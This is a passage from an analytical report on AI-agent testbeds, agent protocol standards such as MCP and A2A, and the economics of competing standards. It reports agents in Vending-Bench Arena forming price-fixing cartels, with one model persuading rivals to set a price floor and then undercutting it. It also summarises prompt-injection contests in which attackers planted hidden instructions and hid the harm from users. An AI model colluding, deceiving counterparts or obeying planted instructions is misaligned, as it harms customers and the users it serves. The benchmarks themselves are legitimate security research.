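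The customers and menus were synthetic, the agents did not learn from one purchase to the next, and the models date from 2025. The code is public, so anyone can test whether newer models still accept the first offer.

### Real goods and unequal agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that traded real goods on behalf of their owners. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded in a workplace chat program without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

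Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time, for study only. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, or Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable. For the same item, Opus agents earned sellers $2.68 more on average than Haiku agents and saved buyers $2.45. The median price was $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent in another version sold it to the same buyer for $38.

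The employees hardly noticed the difference. They rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. The laboratory would likewise know that it had paid £400, but not that a better agent would have paid £370. Telling the agent to bargain hard may not help, since aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices or sales.

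Anthropic presents this test as evidence that agents can represent people in a market. It is good evidence that they can bargain, since they did so without a negotiation protocol. But it did not test whether agents can handle identity, payment and delivery, because the traders were colleagues who would meet in person and their employer settled the balances. Every agent was also a version of Claude, and none was trying to cheat.

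### Cooperating with unfamiliar partners

The Concordia Contest, part of the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference, tested whether agents could cooperate with partners they had never met. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report on entries from 25 teams in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. All the agents ran on the same model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, so no team could win by using a stronger one. The teams wrote only the software around the model, such as memory and decision rules.

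The agents' tasks included haggling over fruit, deciding whether to join a strike, and negotiating an alliance between two villages. In some scenarios, copies of the agent being tested made up most of the group, which showed whether they kept cooperating when a few selfish newcomers joined. In others, the agent had to fit into a group that already had its own way of doing things. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers based the results on 14 hidden ones.

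The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0, the worst possible result in a scenario, to 1, the best. Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Gemma 2 9B was a small model even in 2024, so the score is weak evidence of what agents can do now. But several teams told the organisers afterwards that their agents had done much better on the public practice scenarios than on the hidden ones, which suggests that the agents had learned the practice scenarios rather than how to cooperate.

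### Competing businesses

Vending-Bench Arena rewards models for the profit they make running simulated vending machines at the same location, where they can email, trade with and pay one another. It grew out of Vending-Bench 2, a single-agent test in which a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes complications such as adversarial suppliers and notes that the headline score averages five runs.

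In the July 2026 round, the agents knew that their competitors were AI systems, but not which models they were. Each agent paid $1.50 for a drink. According to Reece's (2026) summary of press coverage, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14, which made its machine the cheapest. Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese-language site TechFeed.

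The agents' cartel fell apart because nothing enforced it. They had no deposit contract like the one two sensor suppliers might use, and the lack of one protected the customers.

Models seem to differ in how readily they collude, even when they come from the same company. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in an earlier round. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less than its predecessors, and also earned less. Collusion increased again in the next tests. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price collusion in the Arena, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

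A few rounds with two or three rivals are enough to show that a model will collude, but not how often it would do so in other settings. The score is the model's bank balance, so a developer who trains a model to rank higher may also be training it to fix prices.

### How often attackers succeed

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, gives agents routine tasks with tools such as email and banking, and plants hostile instructions in the data they read. NIST used it to show that testing with a fixed set of attacks can understate how vulnerable an agent is. The strongest existing attack on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time. Red teams then wrote new attacks for the same agent, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time.

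Gray Swan's 2025 challenge let the public write attacks on AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked agents based on 22 models in 44 scenarios and made them break a policy more than 62,000 times. Direct requests in a chat worked in 5.7% of sessions, while instructions hidden in material the agent read, such as a web page or a log entry, worked in 27.1%. The second figure matters more for a purchasing agent. More capable models were not reliably safer, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

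A follow-up contest covered only hidden instructions. Besides causing the harm, an attack now generally had to leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants and 8,648 successful attacks against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

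Even at a 0.5% success rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which made their task easier than a real attacker's. However, they could not adapt an attack to the agent's reply within a conversation, which made it harder. The organisers switched off extended reasoning for most models but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the gap between the best and worst models may not hold in ordinary use.

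Several companies whose models were tested sponsored this contest, and some of their employees co-wrote the paper. Hiding the models' names from participants and involving two government institutes both reduce the risk of bias. The scores go out of date quickly. Gray Swan has run the contest repeatedly since late 2025, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection.

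In all these tests, people either carried out the attacks or wrote them. The tests measure how well an agent resists manipulation, which is only part of dealing with another agent.

### Agents in the open

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offered a very large number of agents that outsiders had set up for their own reasons, which no simulation can do. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts more than two million registered agents and describes the site as having no human participants. But *Form Without Function* (2026), also about the site, cites a report by the security company Wiz, "Hacking Moltbook: The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control".

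If people could post as agents on Moltbook, a strange post might reflect a model's tendencies, its owner's instructions or somebody's joke. Researchers can still describe the overall pattern. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) concludes that behaviour on the site was either largely a thin imitation of how people behave online or social behaviour very unlike that of people.

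Neither finding provides much evidence about whether agents can trust one another. Moltbook is more useful as an example of what happens without identity binding, because an observer cannot tell from the posts how many owners are behind the two million registrations.

### Do the testbeds duplicate one another?

Moltbook and Project Deal are the only cases here in which agents acted for many different people outside a simulation. In Concordia, 25 independent designers built agents that all used the same model. Vending-Bench Arena mixes models from rival companies, but Andon Labs runs them all. In Magentic Marketplace, the researchers controlled both sides of every sale. An agent can't learn much about strangers from opponents that its own developer built, so the shortage of independently owned agents is a bigger problem than any shortage of testbeds.

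New testbeds are still appearing. *GreyZone* (2026) adds ten applications, 46 attack scenarios and its own leaderboard. It rates automated red-teaming services, which attack agents to find their weaknesses, rather than the agents themselves.

| Testbed | Task | Opponent | Score | Data release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic Marketplace | Buy what a customer wants | Sellers' agents, some deceptive | Customers' total utility | Code is public |
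| Project Deal | Trade employees' belongings | Other Claude agents | Prices, deals, satisfaction | Data and regression results |
| Concordia Contest | Cooperate in social dilemmas | Organisers' and finalists' agents | Share of the best possible result; Elo ranking | Platform is public |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Run a vending machine | Rival companies' models | Final balance | Balances and selected episodes |
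| Gray Swan's follow-up contest | Do routine work safely | Human attackers | Share of attacks that succeed | Test kit and 95 attacks are public; the full data goes to government institutes |
| *GreyZone* | Find weaknesses in applications | Agent applications | Attack objectives achieved | Everything is public |

The market and cooperation tests overlap very little, so an agent could bargain well in Project Deal and still join every cartel in the Arena. The security tests overlap much more. Dziemian and colleagues compare their contest with eight earlier benchmarks, four of which, including AgentDojo, test tool-using agents against hidden instructions. Some of that repetition is wasteful, because each team has to build its own simulated inbox and bank account. But trying new attacks on the same kind of agent is useful, since NIST's new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.

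Scores from overlapping tests usually can't be compared, even when one company runs both tests, which makes the overlap less valuable. In Gray Swan's 2025 challenge, 27.1% of the sessions with hidden instructions ended in a breach, while in the follow-up, 3.2% of attempts succeeded. The first figure divides successes by sessions, which can evidently contain many attempts, and the second divides them by single attempts. Counted by attempts, the 2025 success rate was about 3.4% for direct and hidden attacks together. The follow-up's rate is also higher when counted by formal submissions, which participants could make after trying an attack several times. Of those submissions, 12.8% succeeded, almost the same as the 12.7% success rate across all sessions in 2025.

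The results of the two contests can be read as a large improvement or none. Even the matching figures prove little, because the contests used different models and scenarios, and only the follow-up generally required attackers to hide what they had done.

Readers can confuse two scores even when both come from the same test maker. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished the July competition with the highest balance, $11,182. According to TechFeed, that was the model's average when it ran a machine alone, and against competitors it made about $4,000 less and came second.

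### A common format or independent arenas

A common task format would remove some of this confusion. If every testbed described its tasks, security policies and results in the same way, the laboratory could run one purchasing agent through all of them without writing a new connection for each. Researchers could count breaches per attempt in every testbed. They could also check whether a weakness found in one testbed, such as the preference for first offers, appears in another.

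The objection is that developers would train for the format. Concordia's teams did better on the scenarios they could practise on than on the hidden ones. Developers would put far more effort into training for a single widely used testbed, and an agent might learn to recognise that it was being tested. Independent arenas make this harder because their makers have different ideas about what to test. Microsoft included fake awards, and Andon Labs gave its agents an email account and a reason to fix prices, all of which a committee designing one shared market might have left out.

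These arguments are about different parts of a test. School examinations have a known format and new questions every year, and agent tests could work the same way. The shared part could be small: the task, the security policy, what the attacker may see and do, what counts as one attempt, and a transcript. Each GreyZone scenario already specifies a policy, an attack objective and the attacker's constraints, which is much of that list. Each arena would have its own scenarios and attacks, keep some of them secret and replace them regularly.

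Gray Swan already divides its material in roughly this way. Its test kit is public, so others can try their own attacks, but most of the successful attacks have not been published. However, outsiders cannot check whether a hidden scenario was fair or whether the judge scored it correctly. Publishing scenarios once they have been replaced would help with this and have little downside for the organisers.

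### What prize contests leave behind

ARIA hopes people will use the tools from its arena elsewhere, and the US defence research agency DARPA has already tried something similar. Its two-year AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, asked teams to build systems that find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The top three teams won $8.5m between them, and DARPA required all seven finalists to release their systems as open source.

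The teams built their systems for the contest's interfaces and a generous computing budget, neither of which an ordinary software project has, so releasing the code does not ensure that people will use it. Trail of Bits, which came second, made a separate version of its system that runs on a laptop. DARPA also set aside $1.4m for teams that integrate their technology into real software, which suggests that it did not expect the open code to be adopted without help.

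The contest also had an advantage over ARIA's arena, because a project can use a tool to repair its code without waiting for anyone else to adopt that tool. ARIA could hold back part of each grand prize for a year and pay it only if organisations outside its own contest are by then using the winning tool with one another.

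## Which agent standards overlap and which fit together

Two organisations can use a tool with each other only if they support the same standards, and there are many to choose from. Nate's Newsletter counted six new agent protocols in the year to May 2026. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists three protocols that share the abbreviation ACP: IBM's Agent Communication Protocol; the Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to programming software; and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe. The three do quite different things, so the number of protocols is a poor measure of duplication.

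### A test for redundancy

Four questions give a better measure:

1. Do the two standards do the same job?
2. Do they do it for the same parties?
3. Do they work at the same layer, meaning the same level of the exchange between the parties?
4. Can a user of one deal with a user of the other?

If the first three answers are yes, the standards are redundant. The fourth answer determines how much that matters. Redundant standards waste some developers' time, and they also fragment the market if their users can't deal with each other.

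The third question matters because standards that look alike can still be needed together. For example, a signed web request and a signed grant of authority both concern identity, but the supplier's website would check the request and its sales agent would check the grant.

Whether two standards overlap can also depend on how people use them. MCP and A2A are designed for different jobs, but a supplier could offer "quote a price" as either an MCP tool or an A2A skill, and an agent that supports only MCP could not use the skill. The two standards have also become more similar. MCP now has an extension for long-running work, which lets a server reply with a reference to a job that the client can check, update or cancel. A2A has its own system for tracking such tasks.

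### The main standards in late 2026

| Layer | Standard | Sponsor | Status | Nearest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool access | MCP | Anthropic, now the Agentic AI Foundation | Heavily used; new version since July 2026 | WebMCP, for tools inside web pages |
| Messaging | A2A | Google, now the Agentic AI Foundation | Version 1.0 since March 2026 | ANP |
| Messaging | Agent Communication Protocol | IBM | Merged into A2A in August 2025 | None |
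| Messaging and discovery | Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | Open-source community | Published specification | A2A |
| Discovery | Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) | Microsoft, Google, Hugging Face | Launched in summer 2026 | AGNTCY's directory |
| Discovery | AGNTCY's Agent Directory Service | Cisco, now the Linux Foundation | In operation | ARD |
| Naming | DNS-AID, DN-ANR and AID | Individual authors at the IETF | Drafts | One another |
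| Naming and identity | Agent Name Service (ANS) | GoDaddy is a backer | Promoted as an open standard | DNS-AID |
| Identity | Web Bot Auth | IETF working group | Draft, already in use | None for the same job |
| Authorisation | KYA-OS | Decentralized Identity Foundation | Published specification | Designs based on OAuth |
| Checkout | Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI, Stripe | In use; aimed at large retailers | UCP |
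| Checkout | Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google, Shopify | Published specification | Agentic Commerce Protocol |
| Permission to pay | AP2 | Google | Published specification | Card networks' schemes, in part |
| Payment identity | Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | In use | AP2, in part |
| Moving the money | x402 | Coinbase | In use | Card and bank payments |

WebMCP lets a web page offer its functions to an agent in the browser. A test version of Chrome included it in February 2026, according to the personal site hungyichen.pages.dev. A supplier could use WebMCP for agents that visit its website and MCP for agents that connect directly to its database. A proposal called the Agent Transport Protocol would compete with HTTP, which carries the web's traffic, rather than with the messaging protocols that run on top of HTTP.

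### Where standards have merged

IBM's Agent Communication Protocol and Google's A2A were redundant because both let independently built agents pass work to each other. IBM launched its protocol in March 2025 for its BeeAI agent platform, according to LLM Agents Survey's *Agent Infrastructure & Protocols*. Google launched A2A at about the same time. An agent that supported only one protocol could not work with an agent that supported only the other.

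IBM's agent protocol competed with Google's A2A only briefly. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and IBM merged its protocol into A2A that August, according to *MCP vs A2A in 2026* (2026). IBM's engineers joined A2A's technical steering committee. IBM also changed its own BeeAI software to support A2A, which is better evidence of a merger than an announcement would be.

A2A has since moved again, this time to the Agentic AI Foundation. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced on 27 August that the foundation had accepted A2A as a "Growth Stage" project. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation and has hosted MCP since December 2025. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits the Agentic AI Foundation with bringing IBM's protocol into A2A, but that merger happened about four months before the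 foundation existed.

Putting two standards under one foundation does not make their formats compatible. A common "AI Card" would help by combining A2A's agent cards with the equivalent files for MCP servers, so the supplier could describe its sales agent and its stock database in the same format. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reported in July that the foundation's projects had announced the format but not published a specification.

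### Rival ways to check out and pay

Buying the sensors involves three payment jobs. The agents have to agree on a basket and a total, the buyer's agent has to show that it is allowed to spend the money, and somebody has to move the money.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol and UCP compete because both do the first job for merchants and shopping agents at the same layer. Solenya, a software company, describes how they work. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the merchant publishes a product feed and runs three functions that create, update and complete a checkout. ChatGPT shows the checkout to the customer, and the merchant takes payment through a company such as Stripe. Under UCP, the merchant advertises what its shop can do and tracks each checkout as it changes. A merchant that supports only one protocol needs extra software to serve an agent that supports only the other.

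Supporting both protocols may still make sense for the supplier. If adding UCP costs £2,000 and each order brings £100 in profit, the supplier recovers the cost after 20 extra orders. That cost would be negligible for a large retailer, but a supplier that sells sensors to a few dozen laboratories might never recover it. A small shop could also follow OpenAI's specification perfectly and still not appear in ChatGPT, because OpenAI narrowed its protocol's scope in 2026 to a group of large retailers, according to *The Agent Economy*.

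AP2 and x402 mostly fit together. AP2 covers permission to pay, using signed mandates that record what the buyer approved. With x402, a server responds to a request with a price, and the client pays, usually in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, then resends the request. AP2 accepts cryptocurrency as well as cards and bank transfers, and an extension to A2A lets agents settle through x402. A laboratory could therefore place its order through A2A, prove its authority with AP2 and pay with x402. But if its university's finance office does not allow cryptocurrency and the supplier accepts nothing else, the laboratory can't pay, even though the standards are compatible.

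Card networks have their own schemes. Agentic Ecosystem Daily, an unsigned tracker from January 2026, lists Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as a way to identify agents that make payments and says it was already in production. The protocol overlaps with AP2 to the extent that both help a merchant decide whether to accept an agent's payment.

*The Agent Economy* argues that the payment protocols are converging and that developers can assemble a stack instead of picking one. That is a fair description of AP2 and x402, but each layer is another place where two parties may support different standards. Suppose a buyer and a seller need the same standard for messaging, discovery, identity and payment. If each layer has two equally popular standards and each party supports one at random, they will match on all four layers one time in 16. If everyone settles on A2A for messaging, the chance rises only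 to one in eight.

### Many ways to find an agent

Discovery has more competing standards than payment. Jimenez and colleagues at the telecoms company Ericsson compared 15 discovery mechanisms, not counting ARD, which launched that summer. They divide discovery into five tasks: looking up candidates, naming them, describing them, establishing trust and stating how to interact. Most mechanisms do only some of these. None suits all five situations they consider, which range from a fixed set of bundled tools to an open search of the internet.

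A supplier that wanted every agent to find it would have to publish the same facts several times. Four of the proposals use the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into network addresses. DNS-AID puts one type of record under the label `_agents`, while AID puts a different type under `_agent`, so an agent that checks only one label misses the records under the other. The supplier's website would also need an agent card for A2A and a separate file of agent descriptions for ANP. In a small step toward convergence, A2A now lets sites with several agents list them using an existing IETF standard for advertising software interfaces.

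These duplicates take little work to produce, because a program can generate every file from one description. Separate directories do more harm, since the laboratory's agent can find only the suppliers listed in the directories it searches. MCP's registry lists only MCP servers, and the A2A Registry lists only A2A agents. People have to browse the A2A Registry themselves because software can't query it. AGNTCY's directory lets agents search by skill, but it doesn't natively index A2A's agent cards. If the best sensors cost £370 but their seller is listed only in a directory the agent doesn't search, the laboratory pays £400 without knowing it could have saved £30.

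Directories could avoid this by exchanging their listings. Jimenez and colleagues found three proposals for doing so, but each has its own trust model, identity scheme and way of passing on listings, so systems built on different proposals cannot yet exchange listings.

Companies have a commercial reason to want their own directory. Branscombe notes that whoever controls how agents find services also influences which services they find. Google and Microsoft, two of the companies behind ARD, already run search engines.

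Sponsors tend to describe their standards as complementary to everyone else's. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, contributes to ARD and supports ANS. It says that the two do not compete, because ARD finds agents and ANS identifies them. The first question of the test supports that claim, but ANS still competes with other naming schemes. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* (2026) also describes separate responsibilities emerging, but acknowledges that the approaches overlap, "sometimes awkwardly". Agent Community maintains AID and is organising a bid for the .agent domain ending. Jimenez has an interest too, as the author of one of the 15 mechanisms, but his survey notes that his design does not yet specify how directories would exchange entries.

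A proposed IETF working group called DAWN would address discovery between organisations. It plans to produce agreed terminology, a problem statement, requirements and a gap analysis, but no protocol. The competing protocols therefore have time to gain users before the IETF picks one or writes its own.

### MCP breaks with its earlier versions

A new version of a standard can also be incompatible with earlier versions. On 28 July 2026, MCP's maintainers released a version that the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes as a break from the earlier standard.

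Under the previous version, an agent and a server began with a handshake to agree on a protocol version and a set of features. The server could then issue a session number, which the agent had to attach to every later request. If the laboratory's stock database ran on three machines and the first one opened the session, the other two would not recognise the session number unless all three shared their records. Otherwise, a router had to keep sending the agent back to the first machine.

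The new version has no handshake or sessions. Each request carries the protocol version and the agent's capabilities, so any of the machines can answer it. If a server needs to keep information between requests, it gives the agent a reference, such as a basket number, to include in later ones. If it needs approval halfway through a job, perhaps because delivery has raised the price to £420, it replies with a question, and the agent repeats the original request with the answer attached. Model Context Protocol (2026) says in its release candidate post that this kind of foundational change "needed a clean break".

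The new design makes large services easier to run, but it could lead to duplicate purchases. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) removes the option to resume a reply after the connection breaks, so the agent has to send the request again with a new request number. If the first request had already ordered 20 sensors, the second could order 20 more. A careful supplier would give each order its own number and refuse to fill the same order twice.

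An agent and a server cannot work together if one supports only the new version of MCP and the other supports only an older one. The problem disappears if either side supports both. *Stateless MCP* explains that older agents and servers can also keep using earlier versions with each other until both are ready to change. Under the four questions, the old and new versions of MCP are more clearly redundant than MCP and A2A, since they do exactly the same job.

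The work needed to upgrade depends on what a server does. The Agentic AI Foundation expects most servers that only look things up to need modest updates, while servers that depend on sessions or long-running work will need a broader review. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, singles out advertising technology as an industry that has to rebuild its servers. Even Anthropic, which created MCP, was still adding support for the new version to its Claude products on the day of the release.

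Three older features, Roots, Sampling and Logging, will last longer and keep working for at least twelve months. Sampling lets a server use the language model of the agent that contacts it. Without it, the server's operator needs its own contract with an AI provider and has to pay for the computation, as noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* notes. That could matter to a small supplier whose server relies on its customers' models to answer technical questions.

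Before this version, MCP had no formal policy on removing features, and breaking changes could arrive without warning, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The maintainers now promise at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, and say they do not intend breaking changes to be the norm. They will also require a matching test in MCP's shared test suite before a change to the standard becomes final. This requirement should make it less likely that two programs claiming to support MCP fail to work together.

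### Chinese protocols and national efforts

ANP, which grew out of an open-source project started in China, overlaps with A2A but covers more. It gives each agent a decentralized identifier, describes the agent in a linked-data format called JSON-LD, and specifies how indexing services should collect the descriptions. ANP runs over ordinary web connections, so the laboratory's agent could fetch the description of a sensor maker in Shenzhen. But Jimenez and colleagues found no common schema or mapping between the formats, so if the agent understands only A2A's cards, it would need custom translation to interpret the description. Even with a translation, it would still have to decide whether to trust the sensor maker's identifier.

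Some of the Chinese work takes place in international bodies. In a W3C mailing list message that appears in a post from Cornejo, the initiator of ANP introduces a community group on agent protocols and says the group wants to avoid duplication. Chinese researchers also submitted AgentDNS and DN-ANR to the IETF, though the AgentDNS draft has expired. DN-ANR only turns an agent's name into an address, so in principle it could lead to an A2A agent as easily as to an ANP agent. Shared meetings make a common format more likely, but they have not yet produced one.

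In the United States, interoperability is a stated aim of NIST's initiative on agent standards. 3GPP, the international body that writes mobile network standards, could also become a source of division. It is studying whether 6G networks should register agents, authenticate them and help them find each other, and aims to finish in 2027. One of the studies considers offering network functions to outside agents through MCP, which would help compatibility. But nobody has defined how an agent registered with a mobile operator would relate to one that publishes an A2A card. In a country with only a few operators, their registers could become a national directory that foreign agents can't search.

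### Little duplication, or a land grab?

Flanagan, who follows standards work at the W3C and the IETF, found less direct duplication there than one might expect. She compares two IETF working groups, AIPREF and Web Bot Auth. AIPREF is developing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content, for example for training. Web Bot Auth is working on how to identify the programs that collect the content. A publisher could use both standards.

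In *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, a guest post for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Edwards (2026) calls the situation "a land grab in progress". He finds that tool access and messaging have largely converged on MCP and A2A, but that identity and delegation have many competing approaches and no clear winner. Edwards runs two companies, Authrty and cheqd, and this conclusion suits his commercial interest in identity, but others have said similar things. David Mooter, an analyst at Forrester, also told Branscombe that there was "a land grab". In TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, Matthias Zieger of the software company Digital.ai said that agent identity across different vendors was still an unsolved problem.

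Flanagan and Edwards disagree less than it appears, because they looked at different stages of the process. An IETF working group has a charter that defines its job, so people can object if another group already does that job. But anyone can submit an individual draft, which is how the four DNS proposals were submitted. Edwards also includes specifications that companies publish without going through the IETF or the W3C.

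Xiong and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, describe agent protocols as a layered stack rather than a contest that only one can win. That is accurate for MCP and A2A. Salesforce's Gary Lerhaupt made a similar point when he told TechTarget that the industry had agreed not to "create 15 variants of the same type of job". But "land grab" better describes the competition between standards for discovery, delegation and checkout. Discovery alone has 15 mechanisms, though they don't all do the same job.

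### Downloads, members and working links

MCP has by far the largest adoption figures. Its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) says monthly downloads have quadrupled this year.

One user can account for many downloads, because automated systems often download the same package every time they test a program. A project that runs 500 tests a day could generate 15,000 downloads a month, and about 33,000 such projects would generate half a billion. Growth in downloads could therefore come from more testing as well as more users. Anthropic's directory for Claude lists just over 950 MCP servers, which is a better guide to how many services an ordinary Claude user can connect to, although it leaves out private servers and those listed elsewhere.

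The A2A project said in August 2026 that more than 150 organisations backed the protocol, but *MCP vs A2A in 2026* reports that it had already passed 150 by July 2025. Either support has hardly grown in a year or the project has not updated its count. Backing a protocol also takes less effort than using it. Emerton Data, a consultancy that builds agents for clients, told TechTarget that it uses MCP heavily but does not yet use A2A, because it automates one process at a time.

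Figures from software repositories have similar limits. The Agentic AI Foundation tracks 116 open-source projects using the Linux Foundation's analytics, which can show whether developers are active but not whether two companies' agents have done business with each other. Edwards compared GitHub stars, downloads and commits, and found that the most heavily announced specifications were often not the most widely used. Web Bot Auth has the most downloads among identity standards, but it does not cover delegation, so its lead does not settle which identity standard will prevail.

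Records of actual use are more informative. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, says agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month, which it credits to MCP's adoption there. The figure is self-reported, but it measures work that agents did on another organisation's system.

A2A's equivalent would be the number of pairs of organisations whose agents completed a task together in the past month without custom integration. Its 150 backers could form 11,175 such pairs. The project says that A2A is in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms, but it does not say how many of those deployments connect different companies. Some of the demand for connected agents comes from within single companies. Salesforce told TechTarget that many of its large customers want to connect their separate Salesforce installations.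 A link between two of those installations would count as production use, but it would not be evidence that the laboratory could buy from a supplier it has never met.

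## Why competing standards merge, persist or get bridged

IBM gave up its agent messaging protocol within five months and adopted A2A, but rival protocols for checkout and discovery still coexist. Economists have studied such outcomes since the 1980s, mostly using telephones, computers and video games as examples. They start from the network effect, the benefit to each user of a standard when others adopt it.

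Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, wrote the amount a buyer will pay for a product as

r + v(y),

where r is what the product is worth to that buyer on its own, y is the number of users the buyer expects in its network, and v(y) is the value of being connected to them. In their model, v rises with y, but more slowly as the network grows. Because buyers act on the size they expect, expectations can fulfil themselves. If buyers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. This gives sponsors a good reason to publish long lists of supporters early on.

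### Ten firms and two standards

Suppose ten firms need their agents to deal with one another. Six prefer standard A and four prefer standard B. A firm gets 4 points from using the standard it prefers, nothing from using the other one, and 1 point for every other firm on the same standard.

| | Each of the six A-firms | Each of the four B-firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split between A and B | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 82 |
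| All on A | 4 + 9 = 13 | 0 + 9 = 9 | 114 |
| All on B | 0 + 9 = 9 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 106 |

Every firm would be better off if all ten used A. But a B-firm that moves alone gets only 6 points, one for each firm already on A, so it stays on B, where it gets 7. Two B-firms moving together would break even, and three would gain.

The first mover's loss could be temporary. Once one B-firm has moved, a second gets 7 points by following it and 6 by staying. The third and fourth have even more reason to follow, and all four end up with 9. The split survives only because no firm wants to go first without knowing that the others will follow. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) analyses this problem for gradual transitions. Early adopters suffer most from the temporary incompatibility, which can produce "excess inertia". Firms can also switch too readily, because a new standard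 strands the users of the old one. The last firm left on B would have only 4 points, whether or not the move to A was a good idea.

The B-firms also have a reason to hold out, since they would each get 13 points if everyone chose B. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes this mix of shared and conflicting interests as typical of standards. It cites an earlier model in which committees reach agreement more often than markets do, but take longer.

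Stephen Margolis and Stan Liebowitz object that ownership and contracts can solve many of these problems. In the example, an owner of standard A could pay the first B-firm slightly more than 1 point to switch. The four B-firms could also each commit by contract to switch if the other three do. Agents that write and enforce contracts cheaply would make this easier. The objection is strong for four firms that know each other, but weaker for thousands of small suppliers whose preferences nobody knows.

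### Why large networks resist

The ten firms only use the standards. The companies that sponsor standards have different interests because they can lose customers through compatibility. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society as a whole. Firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when its costs exceed its benefits.

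How firms make their products compatible also matters. A common standard needs the consent of every firm joining it, so a large firm can veto it, while an adapter needs only one willing firm. Suppose one company sells an agent platform to 80 customers and a rival sells one to 20, and each customer brings £100 in profit. The smaller company spends £1,500 on an adapter that connects its platform to the larger one, and 20 customers switch to the smaller company. It earns an extra £2,000, which is £500 more than the adapter cost. But the larger company loses the same £2,000, so society gains only if the adapter is worth more than £1,500 to customers.

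Katz and Shapiro prove that a group with less than half the market may have too strong an incentive to build an adapter. When the two groups are equal in size, the incentive is too weak, because the builder pays the whole cost but shares the benefits with its rival and the customers.

A firm that would otherwise block a common standard can be won over if the other firm compensates it, with money or something else. The seats that IBM's engineers got on A2A's steering committee may have been such compensation. A2A and IBM's protocol were also only months old, so neither sponsor had a large network to protect.

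### How a gateway can preserve a costly split

A gateway is software that translates between two protocols. Suppose one connects A and B and passes on a share q of the value of each contact, where q = 0 means nothing gets through and q = 1 means a perfect translation. If the firms stay split, then

A-firm: 9 + 4q  
B-firm: 7 + 6q  
total: 6(9 + 4q) + 4(7 + 6q) = 82 + 48q.

A B-firm gets 9 points if everyone uses A and 7 + 6q points under the split, so it prefers the split when q exceeds 1/3. The ten firms together get 114 points if everyone uses A and 82 + 48q under the split, so as a group they gain from the split only when q exceeds 2/3.

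| Share q that gets through | Better for the B-firms | Better for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | All on A | All on A |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Split with a gateway | All on A |
| Above 2/3 | Split with a gateway | Split with a gateway |

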